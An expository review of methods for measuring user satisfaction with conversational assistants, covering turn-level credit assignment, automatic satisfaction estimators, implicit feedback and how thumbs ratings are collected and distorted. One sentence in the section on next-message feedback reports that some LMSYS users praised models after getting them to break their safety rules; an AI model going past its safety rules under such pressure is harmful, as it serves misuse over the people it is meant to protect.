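Other conversations can also help trace a total back to individual turns. Suppose a conversation consisting of two clear confirmations totals 10, and one consisting of a clear confirmation and an error message totals 6. If the same kind of reply is always worth the same amount, a confirmation is worth 5 and an error message 1. This method fails when two kinds of reply always occur together, or when a reply's value depends on what came before it, as when repeating the date is helpful once but annoying the third time.

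All of this also assumes that the user's rating is an average. If it reflected only the last reply, the third turn would have to be rated 3, and the first two could have any rating. Tracing a rating back to turns therefore depends on the same disputed question as calculating one from them.

### Learning turn labels from star ratings

*Multiple-instance learning* is a way to train a program when only groups of items have labels. In this case, each group is a conversation and the items are its messages. *Using Customer Service Dialogues for Satisfaction Analysis with Context-Assisted Multiple Instance Learning* (Song, Bing and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to 10,000 chats about clothes and 3,540 about makeup between customers and human staff on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. The chats had about 26 messages each, and customers rated them from one to five stars at the end.

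The program estimates how likely each customer message is to be positive, neutral or negative, taking nearby staff messages into account. It then averages the estimates, using a weight for each message. A positive result means "well satisfied", a neutral one "met" and a negative one "unsatisfied". The program is trained only on whether the final result matches the star rating.

For example, a chat might contain three polite questions and one angry complaint. The program might give each question a 10% chance of being negative and an 80% chance of being neutral, and the complaint a 90% chance of being negative and a 10% chance of being neutral. If all four turns have equal weight, the chat scores 30% negative and 62.5% neutral, so the program would wrongly class an angry customer's chat as "met". If the complaint has a weight of 0.7 and each question 0.1, the chat scores 66% negative.

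Learned weights did work better than a plain average for the chats as a whole, giving the right class for 78% of the clothes chats and 79% of the makeup chats, compared with 67% and 71%. The tone of the customer's first message predicted satisfaction correctly for only 49% of the clothes chats, while always answering "met" would have been right for about 64%. Customers often arrive with a complaint that the staff then resolve.

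The labels for single messages were much weaker. Song and colleagues checked the program's labels against human ones, and it was right for 82.4% of messages in the clothes chats and 64.7% in the makeup chats. But about 79% and 72% of the messages were neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have been nearly as accurate on clothes and more accurate on makeup, though it would have missed every complaint. For negative messages, the trained program had an F1 of 0.56 on clothes and 0.52 on makeup.

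The four-message example shows why this can happen. The program could also rate the conversation "unsatisfied" by labelling all three polite questions negative, and training on star ratings would not penalize that. In the makeup chats that ended with an unsatisfied customer, 60% of the customer's messages were neutral. A program can therefore be useful for finding unhappy customers but unreliable at identifying the message where things went wrong. Even a correct label only describes the tone of the customer's message, and the customer may be reacting to a late parcel rather than to the previous reply.

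### Splitting the score with help from faces

GELI, the method in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024), trains a program to score each turn of a conversation so that the scores add up to the user's final rating. Because the same program scores every conversation, it can learn from similar replies in different conversations.

The study used 1,656 video calls between people, which averaged 31 minutes and about 159 turns. After each call, each participant gave a single rating of how positive or negative they had felt over the whole conversation.

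Lee and colleagues used the listener's facial expressions to narrow down the possible splits. A second program classified the expression after each remark, and training pushed the remark's score towards 1 if the expression was positive and towards 0 otherwise. The training objective was a weighted sum of two squared errors, one for the total and one for the match between the remarks' scores and the expressions.

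| Method | Squared error in the end score | Extra score for turns that got a positive expression |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict the average | 245 | 0 |
| End score only | 172 | 0.007 |
| End score and faces | 177 | 0.063 |

The two trained versions predicted the end score about equally well but divided it differently among the turns. So with real data, as in the three-turn problem, a good fit to the total does not show that the right turns got the credit. The larger figure for the version with faces doesn't prove that its split is correct, because that version was trained partly to match the faces and because people also smile out of politeness.

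### Asking a language model to divide the score

*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) uses a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to divide a conversation's final score among one speaker's remarks. The prompt contains the transcript, the score and an instruction to give each remark a positive, negative or zero share so that the shares add up to the score. A second version adds descriptions of the listener's voice, gaze and expression.

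The squared error in the total fell to about 25 for both versions, compared with 177 for GELI, but the language model was given the total and told to match it. On the comparison with facial expressions, the text-only version scored −0.001 and the version with descriptions 0.012, both below GELI's 0.063. In one call, a speaker asked whether the other had finished college. The text-only version rated this as neutral or slightly positive, while the version with descriptions gave it a negative share, possibly because the listener looked uncomfortable. The paper also warns that small changes to the prompt can change the shares considerably.

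A prompt's instructions can rule out some scores. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) includes, for comparison, a prompt for dividing a reward of 1.0 among an assistant's replies in a medical conversation. Each share must be between 0 and 1, so a harmful reply can receive 0 but not a negative score.

Neither GELI nor its 2025 successor compared the share of the dialogue rating it assigned to each turn with the listeners' own ratings of single turns. ConvSearch would allow such a test because its users rated both single turns and whole dialogues. Researchers could hide the turn ratings, split each dialogue rating across its turns, and check how often the reply the user liked least gets the lowest share.

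### Fixed rules and measurements along the way

A simpler option is to divide credit by a fixed rule. *UserRL* (2025) compares several, including equal credit for every turn and *reward-to-go*, which gives each turn its own reward plus all later rewards, with more distant rewards counting less. Suppose Conversation A earns a single reward of 1 for the successful booking on turn 6, and each step back multiplies it by 0.8. The first turn, a helpful list of hotels, gets 0.33. The fourth, which books the wrong weekend, gets 0.64. Reward-to-go can credit early replies that make later success possible, but when the only reward comes at the end, it also credits mistakes made before the conversation succeeded.

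Recent work on simulated users avoids much of the guessing by measuring something after every reply. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, do this for emotional support. A language model judges how far the simulated user's needs remain unmet on three scales, and the distance d_t from zero summarizes them. The reward for a turn is the improvement it brings:

r_t = d_{t−1} − d_t

If the three values go from (3, 4, 0) to (3, 0, 0), the distance falls from 5 to 3 and the reply gets a reward of 2. Over a whole conversation, the rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final one, so the measured distances determine each reply's share of the total. If the distance itself were the reward, a poor reply late in a good conversation would still score well. Interaction Quality has a similar weakness when engineers use it to find a faulty turn.

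Since some replies help only later, Zhang and colleagues also credit each turn with the improvements that follow it. *EIBench* (2026) likewise rewards changes in a simulated user's emotions and willingness to engage. For assistants that need to ask questions, *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) scores each question by how much new information it brings out, plus an estimate of its later effects. The assistant in Conversation A asks for dates the user has already given, so its question would bring out nothing new.

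These measurements are only as accurate as the simulation. Real users do not report three numbers after each reply, and a language model's estimate of someone's unmet needs may differ from what that person would say.

A team can also keep the end score whole and score the turns separately. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026), a paper on sales assistants, keeps one reward for the whole session and uses separate rules to score each turn for repetition, length and tone. Because the turn scores don't have to add up to the session's result, this approach suits qualities that appear only over a whole conversation. But the turn scores show only whether a reply followed the rules, so a short, polite, original reply can score well even if it books the wrong weekend.

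## Estimating satisfaction when users do not rate

All the methods so far rely on ratings from users or annotators, but most conversations have none. Users skip the survey or leave before it appears, and outside annotators can read only a small sample. Ratings of an old assistant also do not show how users would like its replacement. A program that estimates satisfaction from the text can cover every conversation and flag dissatisfaction early enough for a human to take over.

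A program can estimate satisfaction with a turn, s_t, from the conversation through that reply. Many programs also use the user's next message, which is useful evidence but arrives too late to stop a bad reply. Estimates of satisfaction with a dialogue, S, use the whole conversation. Developers train or test both turn-level and dialogue-level programs on conversations that someone has rated, so any faults in those ratings carry over to the estimates.

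### From hand-made features to neural networks

Engelbrecht and colleagues fit a *hidden Markov model* to the ratings from their 2009 restaurant experiment. The model treats satisfaction as a hidden state that can change after each turn. It uses rated conversations to estimate how likely each change is, and how likely logged events, such as a misunderstanding, are in each state. Other early programs, including those for the Pittsburgh bus line, predicted ratings from hand-picked features, such as the number of failed speech recognitions.

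Later programs estimate satisfaction from the words themselves. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *User Satisfaction Estimation with Sequential Dialogue Act Modeling in Goal-oriented Conversational Systems*, added *dialogue acts*, which are labels for what the user is doing in a message, such as adding details or asking for a human agent. A single act can be ambiguous. In two shop chats that the paper reproduces, both customers end by asking for a human agent, but only the first is satisfied. That customer had moved naturally from topic to topic, while the second had repeated the same acts.

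USDA estimates user satisfaction from both the content of a conversation and the order of its dialogue acts. One neural network tracks the content, another tracks the acts, and a learned weight sets how much each contributes to the estimate. If nobody has labelled the acts, USDA groups similar messages and uses the groups instead.

*Modeling User Satisfaction Dynamics in Dialogue via Hawkes Process* (Ye, Hu and Yilmaz, 2023) uses satisfaction at earlier turns to help estimate satisfaction at the current one. A Hawkes process describes events that make further events more likely, as an earthquake does with aftershocks, and the effect normally fades at a fixed rate. The paper's model, ASAP, instead feeds its own estimates for the turns so far into a neural network that learns how much each one matters, so a bad second turn can still affect the estimate at turn ten.

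The table compares the two programs, neither of which had labelled acts. The scores are F1 averaged over three classes (dissatisfied, neutral and satisfied):

| Dialogues | USDA | ASAP |
|---|---|---|
| Bookings (MWOZ) | 48.9 | 55.0 |
| Everyday tasks (SGD) | 57.0 | 62.1 |
| Film recommendations (ReDial) | 53.4 | 61.6 |
| Chinese shop chats (JDDC) | 61.7 | 65.3 |

ASAP did better on all four, but paid annotators labeled the USS dataset, so both programs were predicting an annotator's opinion. Annotators who score a dialogue in order may let one score influence the next, and some of ASAP's gain could come from learning that habit. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their program does not account for differences between users, who may feel differently about the same dialogue.

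### What a user's reaction reveals

Implicit feedback is easiest to read when the user complains outright, but most of it is less clear.

A rephrased request often means that the reply missed the point. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025), for example, found lower satisfaction in troubleshooting conversations with more repetition. But users also rephrase because their first request was vague, or because they liked the answer and want another version.

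A correction seems to be stronger evidence, though some corrections depend on requirements the user had not yet stated. When the user in Conversation A objects to the wrong weekend, the previous reply was clearly at fault. But in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and only afterwards mentions that it has to be vegan. They had a language model sort real complaints and corrections, and it labelled only 47.9% as applying to everyone who asked the same question. The rest can show that the particular user was unhappy, but not that the reply was bad.

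Users can thank an assistant out of politeness, or before they discover a problem. The user in Conversation B might well have thanked the assistant for confirming the dates, two turns before learning that the room was gone. *WildFeedback* (2024) lists gratitude among its signs of satisfaction, along with praise, friendly jokes, learning something and following the assistant's advice. GPT-4 identified these signs with 91.7% accuracy, but its precision and recall were only about 73%. Even a perfect score would not show that the thanks were sincere.

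Silence is the hardest to interpret, since it follows success in Conversation A and failure in Conversation B.

### How much the next message tells

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations with language models. Each message was labelled as praise, no feedback, or one of four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing, pointing out an error, correcting it or asking for clarification. More than half of these messages contained feedback, most of it negative.

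In LMSYS, a collection of conversations in which people mostly tested and compared models, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average. Many came from users who were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and praised it when it did. These users may have been satisfied, but a company would not want its model to give more replies like those.

Finding feedback automatically was difficult. When GPT-4o-mini labelled whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and only 61% of the messages it flagged contained any. That model dates from 2024, and a current one would probably do better.

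Newer models have not solved the harder problem of telling whether the user was dissatisfied. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. Programs had to pick out the messages that followed those replies, which made up 17.8% of the total. They were scored by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly a program's average precision as it goes from flagging only the likeliest messages to flagging all of them. Guessing would score 17.8%.

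| Program | Reply only | User's next message only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small, trained on these conversations | 32.0% | 33.1% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.1, no examples | 20.3% | 25.9% | 19.9% |

The user's reaction helped GPT-5.1 a little, but BERT-small did about as well from the assistant's reply alone. GPT-5.1 did worse when given both the reply and the reaction, apparently because it misclassified changes of topic as annoyance. In one case, the assistant explained how to program a search function, and the user answered with a line of code for displaying the results. GPT-5.1 classified this as dissatisfaction, but the user had not marked the reply.

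Comparing a message with the user's previous one can help estimate satisfaction. One user asked for an Instagram profile for an Apple Watch shop, got a wordy one and replied "shorter". That word means little alone, but the change from a full request to a curt command is informative. One program for detecting unusual messages improved from 20.0% to 32.8% when it was also given the previous message. These scores may be slightly too high, because Saito and colleagues split the data by message, so a program could be trained on one part of a conversation and tested on another.

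### Informative about users, noisy for training

Liu and colleagues also tested whether complaints could help improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite replies that had drawn negative feedback, once using only the original request and once using the complaint as well, then trained two small models on the rewrites. Including the complaint improved the small models' results on short test questions in three of four comparisons, but lowered them on longer, harder questions in all four. The researchers suggest that the harder questions already stated clearly what the user wanted, so a model trained to guess at unstated wishes followed the instructions less closely.

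Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that user feedback looks less useful than it is because automatic judges overlook the improvements it produces. They had two models revise real replies with and without the user's complaint. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, while the smaller Qwen3-8B fixed it in 53% and 26%. They then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose the better revision in cases where only the one made with the complaint had fixed the problem. It chose that revision in only 34% of Gemini 3 Flash's cases and 54% of Qwen3-8B's.

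The judge could also call a tie, so 34% is not necessarily worse than guessing. A model decided which problems counted as fixed, and on these real complaints it agreed only weakly with a human check (kappa 0.24). A second test, with errors planted in good replies, provides better evidence. Agreement there was much higher (kappa 0.81), but the judge still failed to choose the repaired reply in 45% of Gemini's cases and 19% of Qwen's. A judge that misses what the user complained about is likely to overestimate that user's satisfaction.

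### SPUR: a scoring guide learned from rated conversations

The simplest language model judge gets a conversation and an instruction to rate the user's satisfaction. It has to decide for itself what satisfaction looks like. SPUR, the method in Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, first works out a scoring guide, or rubric, from conversations that already have a label. It uses GPT-4 in three steps:

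1. GPT-4 reads each labelled conversation and lists up to three ways in which the user showed satisfaction or dissatisfaction.
2. It condenses these lists into ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction. There are too many to read at once, so it works in batches and adds the rubric from one batch to the next.
3. For a new conversation, it decides whether each sign is present. If so, it scores from 1 to 10 how much that sign is likely to affect the user's overall satisfaction. An absent sign gets 0.

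The final score is

R = Σ aᵢ − Σ bⱼ

where the aᵢ are the ten satisfaction scores and the bⱼ the ten dissatisfaction scores. R therefore runs from −100 to 100, the range that *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) gives when it uses SPUR to study how well an assistant's answers match a user's expertise.

Suppose the user in Conversation A accepts one of the suggested hotels (+6) and says thanks at the end (+8), but also corrects the weekend (−9) and complains about repeating the details (−4). The score is 14 − 13 = 1. A short, dull conversation with none of the twenty signs would score 0. The two scores are almost the same, but the list of signs shows how the conversations differ, which helps anyone who has to fix the assistant.

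Lin and colleagues compared SPUR with other methods on Microsoft's assistant Bing Copilot and on three of the collections that ASAP used. The scores are F1 averaged over the classes, with more weight for the more common class:

| Method | Copilot | MWOZ | SGD | ReDial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPUR | 75.4 | 59.0 | 72.6 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4 with no rubric or examples | 68.3 | 53.6 | 71.9 | 57.0 |
| Regression on a numerical summary of the text | 73.3 | 29.1 | 39.4 | 33.6 |
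| ASAP | 58.4 | 52.5 | 66.3 | 58.3 |

SPUR scored highest on every dataset, but it beat plain GPT-4 by less than a point on SGD and a simple regression by about two points on Copilot. The methods learned from only about 400 labelled Copilot conversations and fewer than 100 in each of the other datasets, which favours a large language model over a neural network trained from scratch. With more Copilot data, combining SPUR's scores with the regression gave the best results.

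The rubric has to fit the system being evaluated. Replacing Copilot's rubric with one learned from the target data raised F1 by 20.8% on MWOZ and by about 9% on the other two datasets. Copilot's users mostly complained about wrong information, while a common problem in the MWOZ bookings was having to accept a less suitable option than requested.

SPUR was also much less accurate when it had to recognize neutral cases. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) counted scores between −k and k as neutral, for a chosen cut-off k, and found SPUR right in only 48% to 56% of cases on the same three collections. Three classes are harder to tell apart than two, but the cancelling in Conversation A may also contribute, since the cut-off treats a conversation with strong positives and negatives that cancel out the same as an uneventful one.

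A further difficulty is that none of the labels came from asking people about the whole conversation. The Copilot labels were thumbs ratings, which SPUR treats as ratings of the whole conversation. If the user in Conversation B had given the third reply a thumbs-up and rated nothing afterwards, SPUR would have learned from that conversation as an example of satisfaction. For the other three collections, the researchers converted the USS annotators' turn ratings into one label per conversation.

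Running GPT-4 on all of Copilot's conversations, more than five billion by then, would have cost too much, so the team trained small classifiers to detect two of the rubric's items, gratitude and negative feedback. They ran the classifiers on live traffic for a week. Users gave more of their praise through thumbs ratings and more of their complaints in messages, so estimates from text can catch dissatisfaction that the ratings miss.

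### Judges that agree with outsiders

Language model judges often look better when compared with outside readers rather than with the users themselves. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, two judges agreed with the human annotators 59.0% of the time, more often than the annotators agreed with each other. In *Clarify User Expertise* (2026), a judge's agreement with people was between 0.74 and 0.85 on a chance-corrected scale, about as high as agreement among the people. But that judge had to match the combined score of several people for each session, which evens out the personal taste that an actual user's rating includes.

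*Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that satisfaction declined as programming conversations grew longer and turned to fixing errors. This is plausible, but a model produced the satisfaction scores, and the reviewers who checked them were not the programmers who had held the conversations.

A model's estimate of user satisfaction is no better than a human rating as a sign of task success. Bodhwani and colleagues found that the assistant had failed in 325 (62.1%) of the 523 airline conversations that a model judge rated as satisfactory.

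### PersTurnBench: learning how one person rates

Wang and colleagues compared judges' ratings with those of the people who held the conversations. Participants planned meals, gifts, trips or a course of study with an assistant, and rated each of its replies from 1 to 5 after the conversation. The test covers 90 users and 6,474 replies. The judge, Qwen3-8B, may be given a user's ratings from the other kinds of task, but not from the one it is judging. For example, it might use someone's ratings of replies about meals and gifts to estimate their ratings of replies about trips.

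The method first condenses the user's history into a short memory, which includes the user's average score, preferred format, and two thresholds. The threshold for an acceptable reply comes from comparing replies the user rated 3 with those rated 4, and the threshold for an excellent reply comes from comparing 4s with 5s. One user might give a travel plan a 4 only if it includes prices, and a 5 only if it also has a timetable. The judge checks whether a new reply meets the first threshold. If it does, the judge gives it a 4 or 5. If not, the judge gives it a score from 1 to 3, depending on how serious its faults are.

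The last step, calibration, fits the scores to the user's own scale. It ranks all the judge's scores for that user and kind of task, from 0 for the lowest to n − 1 for the highest, and replaces each with

F⁻¹((rank + 0.5) / n)

where F⁻¹ finds the rating at that point in the user's past ratings, sorted from low to high. Suppose 10% of a user's past ratings were 3, 30% were 4 and 60% were 5, and there are ten new replies. The lowest-ranked reply is at 0.05 and becomes a 3. The next three, at 0.15 to 0.35, become 4s, and the other six become 5s.

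Fixing how many replies get each rating corrects for a judge that is too harsh or too generous. But the ten replies then always get one 3, three 4s and six 5s, however good they are, so this version cannot show that an assistant has improved. To avoid this problem when comparing assistants, the benchmark ranks each new score against a fixed reference set.

The table shows how well several methods predicted the users' ratings. A reply rated 3 or lower counts as dissatisfying.

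| Method | Correlation with users' ratings | F1 for dissatisfying replies |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on other users' ratings | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| SPUR-style rubric | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Judge with a few examples, no user history | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Best judge with no user history | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Copying the user's rating of the most similar past reply | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Judge with user memory and calibration | 0.36 | 0.37 |

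Knowing the user clearly matters, but copying one of their old ratings, without judging the new reply, achieves most of the 0.36 correlation. Some people give nearly everything a 5 and others rarely do, so a method can raise its correlation across all users just by identifying who tends to rate high. The correlation within each user's ratings would better test whether the judge can tell which replies that person found good or bad.

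The memory-based judge has a clearer lead in finding dissatisfying replies, although its F1 of 0.37 is still low. In the full collection, about 16% of ratings were 3 or lower. If the share was similar in the test replies, a program that flagged every reply would have an F1 of about 0.27, the same as the judge with a few examples. On a subset of 20 users, replacing Qwen3-8B with the stronger GPT-5.4-mini raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.42 but F1 only from 0.41 to 0.42.

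Wang and colleagues nevertheless use the judge to rank newer assistants on 300 fixed requests, and estimate that between 1.3% and 13.7% of the assistants' replies would leave users dissatisfied. The error margins on the average scores account for differences between users but not for the judge's mistakes. Wang and colleagues recommend using the benchmark to screen out weak assistants before a user study, which is reasonable, but it is too imprecise to separate assistants with similar scores.

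### Turns and sessions compared

An appendix to the same paper tests the approach on 584 sessions from URS, a dataset in which users rated each session as a whole.

| | Single replies | Whole sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, judge with no user history or examples | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Correlation, best judge | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| F1 for dissatisfaction, judge with no user history or examples | 0.17 | 0.52 |
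| F1 for dissatisfaction, best judge | 0.37 | 0.52 |

Predictions correlated less strongly with session ratings than with turn ratings. Wang and colleagues point out that a session rating compresses many effects into one number, and that URS has no user profiles. F1 was higher for sessions, though the best judge there was hardly better at finding dissatisfied users than one given no information about them. F1 tends to be higher when dissatisfaction is more common, so the two F1 columns cannot show which level is easier to estimate.

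The sessions also came from different people with different requests. A fair comparison would need ratings at both levels for the same conversations, as in ConvSearch.

### Checks before trusting an estimate

How far to trust a satisfaction estimate depends first on whether it was tested against users' own ratings or outside annotators' labels. Agreement with annotators shows that a program can replace them, which saves money, but it doesn't show how accurately either set of labels reflects what users felt. Trust also depends on whether the users who gave ratings resemble those who didn't. SPUR's Copilot results, for example, come entirely from people who clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, so they may not apply to other users.

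Results for dissatisfied users need to be reported separately, because an average can hide complete failure on them. *CAUSE* notes that test sets for task-oriented systems contain far more satisfied users than dissatisfied ones, and uses language models to write altered versions of the dialogues that add dissatisfied cases. Suppose 90% of users are satisfied and a program always answers "satisfied". Its F1 is 0.95 for satisfied users and 0 for dissatisfied ones. The average is still 0.85 when weighted by class size, as in the SPUR comparison, but 0.47 when both classes are weighted equally, as in the ASAP comparison.

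An estimate meant for live use must not depend on anything that happens later. At the fourth turn of Conversation B, a program may use the first four turns but not the error message at the end or the user's departure two turns later. ASAP meets this requirement if the alarm can wait for the user's reaction to each reply. SPUR as tested uses finished conversations, which is fine for a weekly report but not for live use. The calibrated scores in the main PersTurnBench results can't be produced live either, because each reply's rank depends on replies the user has not yet received. A live version could instead rank each new score against the judge's scores for the same user's earlier conversations, but it would need a new test, since the 0.36 and 0.37 come from the version that uses later replies.

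## Thumbs ratings and end-of-chat surveys in language model assistants

Language model assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let users rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A few products also ask about the whole session. Thumbs ratings are turn-level and session surveys are dialogue-level, so each has the usual weaknesses of its type, plus some that come from how companies collect it.

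### What the assistants ask and what the companies keep

When users rate a response in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, the company collects the conversation along with the rating. ChatGPT and Claude have thumbs up and thumbs down buttons. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train its models on the entire conversation after a user rates a response, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states that the company stores the whole conversation with the rating. Gemini's buttons are labelled "Good response" and "Bad response", and users can add a reason. Google collects the associated conversation, and trained staff review feedback, according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*.

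Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sometimes asks users to rate a session with the question "How is Claude doing this session?" According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company records only the rating. The program then asks whether Anthropic may look at the session transcript to improve the product, and uploads it for that purpose only if the user chooses "Yes".

| Product | What the user rates | Where the question appears | What the company keeps |
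|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A reply | With the reply | The conversation, possibly for training |
| Claude | A reply | With the reply | The conversation, for up to five years |
| Gemini | A reply | Below the reply | The conversation, for up to three years |
| Claude Code | The session | During the session | The rating, plus the transcript for up to six months if the user agrees |

Products for businesses vary more. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, clicking a thumb opens a pane that asks what the user liked or what went wrong, but an employer's IT department can turn feedback off. OpenAI's Playground, where developers try out its models, offers only a thumbs-down, and only if the organization has agreed to share feedback. Those clicks can show what developers complain about, but nobody can calculate an approval rate from them.

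TestingCatalog's *ICYMI* reported in 2024 that some ChatGPT users might also see a feedback prompt after their conversation. Anthropic's *Create surveys for your organization* describes how administrators of company accounts can send their staff short questions inside Claude, but these ask how people use Claude in general. An employee who says that Claude saves them time could be thinking of many conversations, so the answer is neither a turn rating nor a dialogue rating.

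Companies can learn less from thumbs ratings when they don't keep a record of who gave them. Anthropic removes the user's ID from thumbs feedback before using it and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. That protects privacy, but an analyst presumably can't tell whether twenty thumbs-downs came from twenty people or from one harsh rater. Wang and colleagues' judge performed much better when given a person's past ratings, but correcting for individual rating habits in this way requires linking each person's ratings.

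In Claude Code's session survey, a rating without a transcript can show that a user was unhappy but not which reply was responsible. Anthropic can investigate only the sessions of users who rated the session and then agreed to upload the transcript. Developers working on confidential code may be especially likely to refuse, because the upload includes source code and file contents. The program removes only API keys and tokens (codes that give software access to other services) in formats it recognizes.

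### How 40 products collect feedback

Generative AI products rarely ask users to rate a whole chat. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features. Eight had no way to give feedback on those features. In the other 32, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down was the most common format. Many products let users rate a single text reply, but far fewer let them rate an image or an entire chat. Nearly all of the 32 asked for negative feedback, but they ​asked for positive feedback less often or with fewer questions.

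The list of products dates from March 2025 and covers only free services in English, mostly from large companies. It is a good guide to common designs but can't show how common each one is across the industry today.

Frik and colleagues also had 24 eBay employees assess the feedback tools of several products, and watched 13 eBay buyers and sellers try a prototype. Small design choices affected whether people would give a rating. Some products hid the buttons until the user moved the mouse over the reply or, on a phone, pressed and held it. Others offered thumbs up and thumbs down on their website but only negative feedback in their app, or none.

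Asking for details can also put people off. Cloudscape's *Generative AI feedback*, a design guideline from Amazon, recommends opening a box with further questions when the user clicks thumbs down. Frik and colleagues warn that users who think they have to fill in such a form may leave without submitting even their vote. Since products mostly ask for details after a thumbs-down, this would remove more negative votes than positive ones.

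A company that counts only thumbs ratings may miss some of the most serious complaints. In the prototype tests, participants who imagined an unhelpful or irrelevant reply went straight to the thumbs, but some who imagined harmful content or a technical fault skipped them and looked for a "Report" option or customer support. The study had 13 participants acting out scenarios, so it can't show how often this happens, but a team can check by adding problem reports to its count of dissatisfied users.

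### Whether a thumb rates the reply or the chat

Users don't always know what they are rating. Frik and colleagues' participants disagreed about whether the thumbs applied to a generated item or to the AI feature as a whole, even when the screen showed only one item. When a reply combined text with recommended products, some thought the thumbs applied only to the products. Placing the thumbs on top of an image made it clearer that they applied to the image, but some people then overlooked the buttons.

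Companies also interpret the same buttons differently. ChatLab's *Conversation rating* describes thumbs that appear below a chatbot's latest reply, yet the company calls them a rating of the conversation. In HighLevel's *How to Provide Feedback on Ask AI Responses*, a thumb rates a single answer, including any table or diagram in it. Someone who has used both would have no reason to guess that the buttons mean different things.

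A company that treats thumbs as ratings of whole conversations can rank Conversations A and B in the wrong order. Suppose the user in A, who got a room, gives only a thumbs-down for the wrong weekend, and the user in B, who left without a room, gives only a thumbs-up for the correct dates and price. The company would count the user in A as dissatisfied and the user in B as satisfied.

The label would be clearer if it named the thing to rate, as in Frik and colleagues' suggestion, "Share feedback on image". A team that already has many thumbs ratings could ask a random sample of raters, right after they click, whether they meant the last reply or the chat so far. If nearly all meant the reply, the team can use the thumbs as turn ratings with some confidence.

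Yes-or-no ratings also lose detail. A thumbs-up doesn't distinguish a 4 from a 5 on a five-point scale, and a user who would give a 3 has no suitable button. Frik and colleagues nevertheless recommend thumbs over stars, because participants found a five-star scale unclear and too much work. One complained of "too many shades of gray". In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed early ChatGPT users about its feedback features and concluded that the design encourages quick, frequent comments on the system's performance. This design works better for reporting a wrong answer than for reporting a problem that builds up over twenty turns.

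Most people who give a thumbs rating probably do so soon after reading the reply, before they have tried the advice. Frik and colleagues recommend giving users perhaps 5 to 10 seconds to withdraw a rating and then disabling the buttons, because participants were confused about what a second click would do. They suggest that later research test an option to edit ratings. Without one, a user who gives a recipe a thumbs-up and finds an hour later that it doesn't work cannot change the rating.

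### Few published response rates

The major companies' help pages don't give a response rate for thumbs ratings, which is the share of replies that users rate. Older announcements also leave it out. According to Search Engine Roundtable, Microsoft said in 2023 that 71% of ratings for AI answers in its new Bing were thumbs up, but the announcement didn't include the number of unrated answers.

Session surveys are no better documented. *Introducing: Code Canary* (2026) criticizes Anthropic for collecting Claude Code ratings without showing users the combined results, and proposes an independent survey. Agnost AI, a software vendor, reports that Anthropic's survey appears in 0.5% of sessions and offers three answers: bad, fine and good. If that is right, the survey would appear 5,000 times in a million sessions, but the share of those surveys that users answer is unknown. Anthropic could probably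 calculate this share, since its policy treats "Dismiss" as a response.

The closest figure to a response rate comes from an experiment in *Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026), where 110 of 199 participants (55%) rated at least one writing prompt as helpful or not helpful. They took part for money or course credit and had to spend at least 15 minutes on the task, so ordinary users have less reason to click. The share of prompts rated must also have been below 55%, unless those 110 participants rated every prompt they saw.

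### How thumbs can make an assistant look worse

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 replies and 90% of them satisfy the user. Users give a thumbs-up to 0.5% of the satisfying replies and a thumbs-down to 3% of the dissatisfying ones, and rate no others. That produces 9,000 × 0.005 = 45 thumbs-ups and 1,000 × 0.03 = 30 thumbs-downs, so 45 / 75 = 60% of the ratings are positive.

In general,

approval = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

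where p is the share of replies that satisfy, a is the chance that a user rates a satisfying reply, and b is the chance that a user rates a dissatisfying one. Only the ratio of a to b matters. If both chances were ten times as high, the company would have 750 ratings instead of 75 and still see 60%.

By the same formula, Microsoft's 71% is consistent with a wide range of true satisfaction rates. If dissatisfied Bing users were six times as likely to click as satisfied ones, as in the invented example, about 94% of answers were satisfying, but if the reverse was true, only about 29% were. If both groups were about equally likely to click, 71% was about right.

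Many teams accept that the level is wrong but still watch for changes. This works only if people's rating habits and the buttons stay the same. The table shows what would happen to the 60% after three different changes:

| Change | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 30 | 60% |
| 95% of replies satisfy instead of 90% | 47.5 | 15 | 76% |
| Dissatisfied users rate 4.5% of replies instead of 3% | 45 | 45 | 50% |
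| The company adds 10,000 equally good replies from an app that has only a thumbs-down button | 45 | 60 | 43% |

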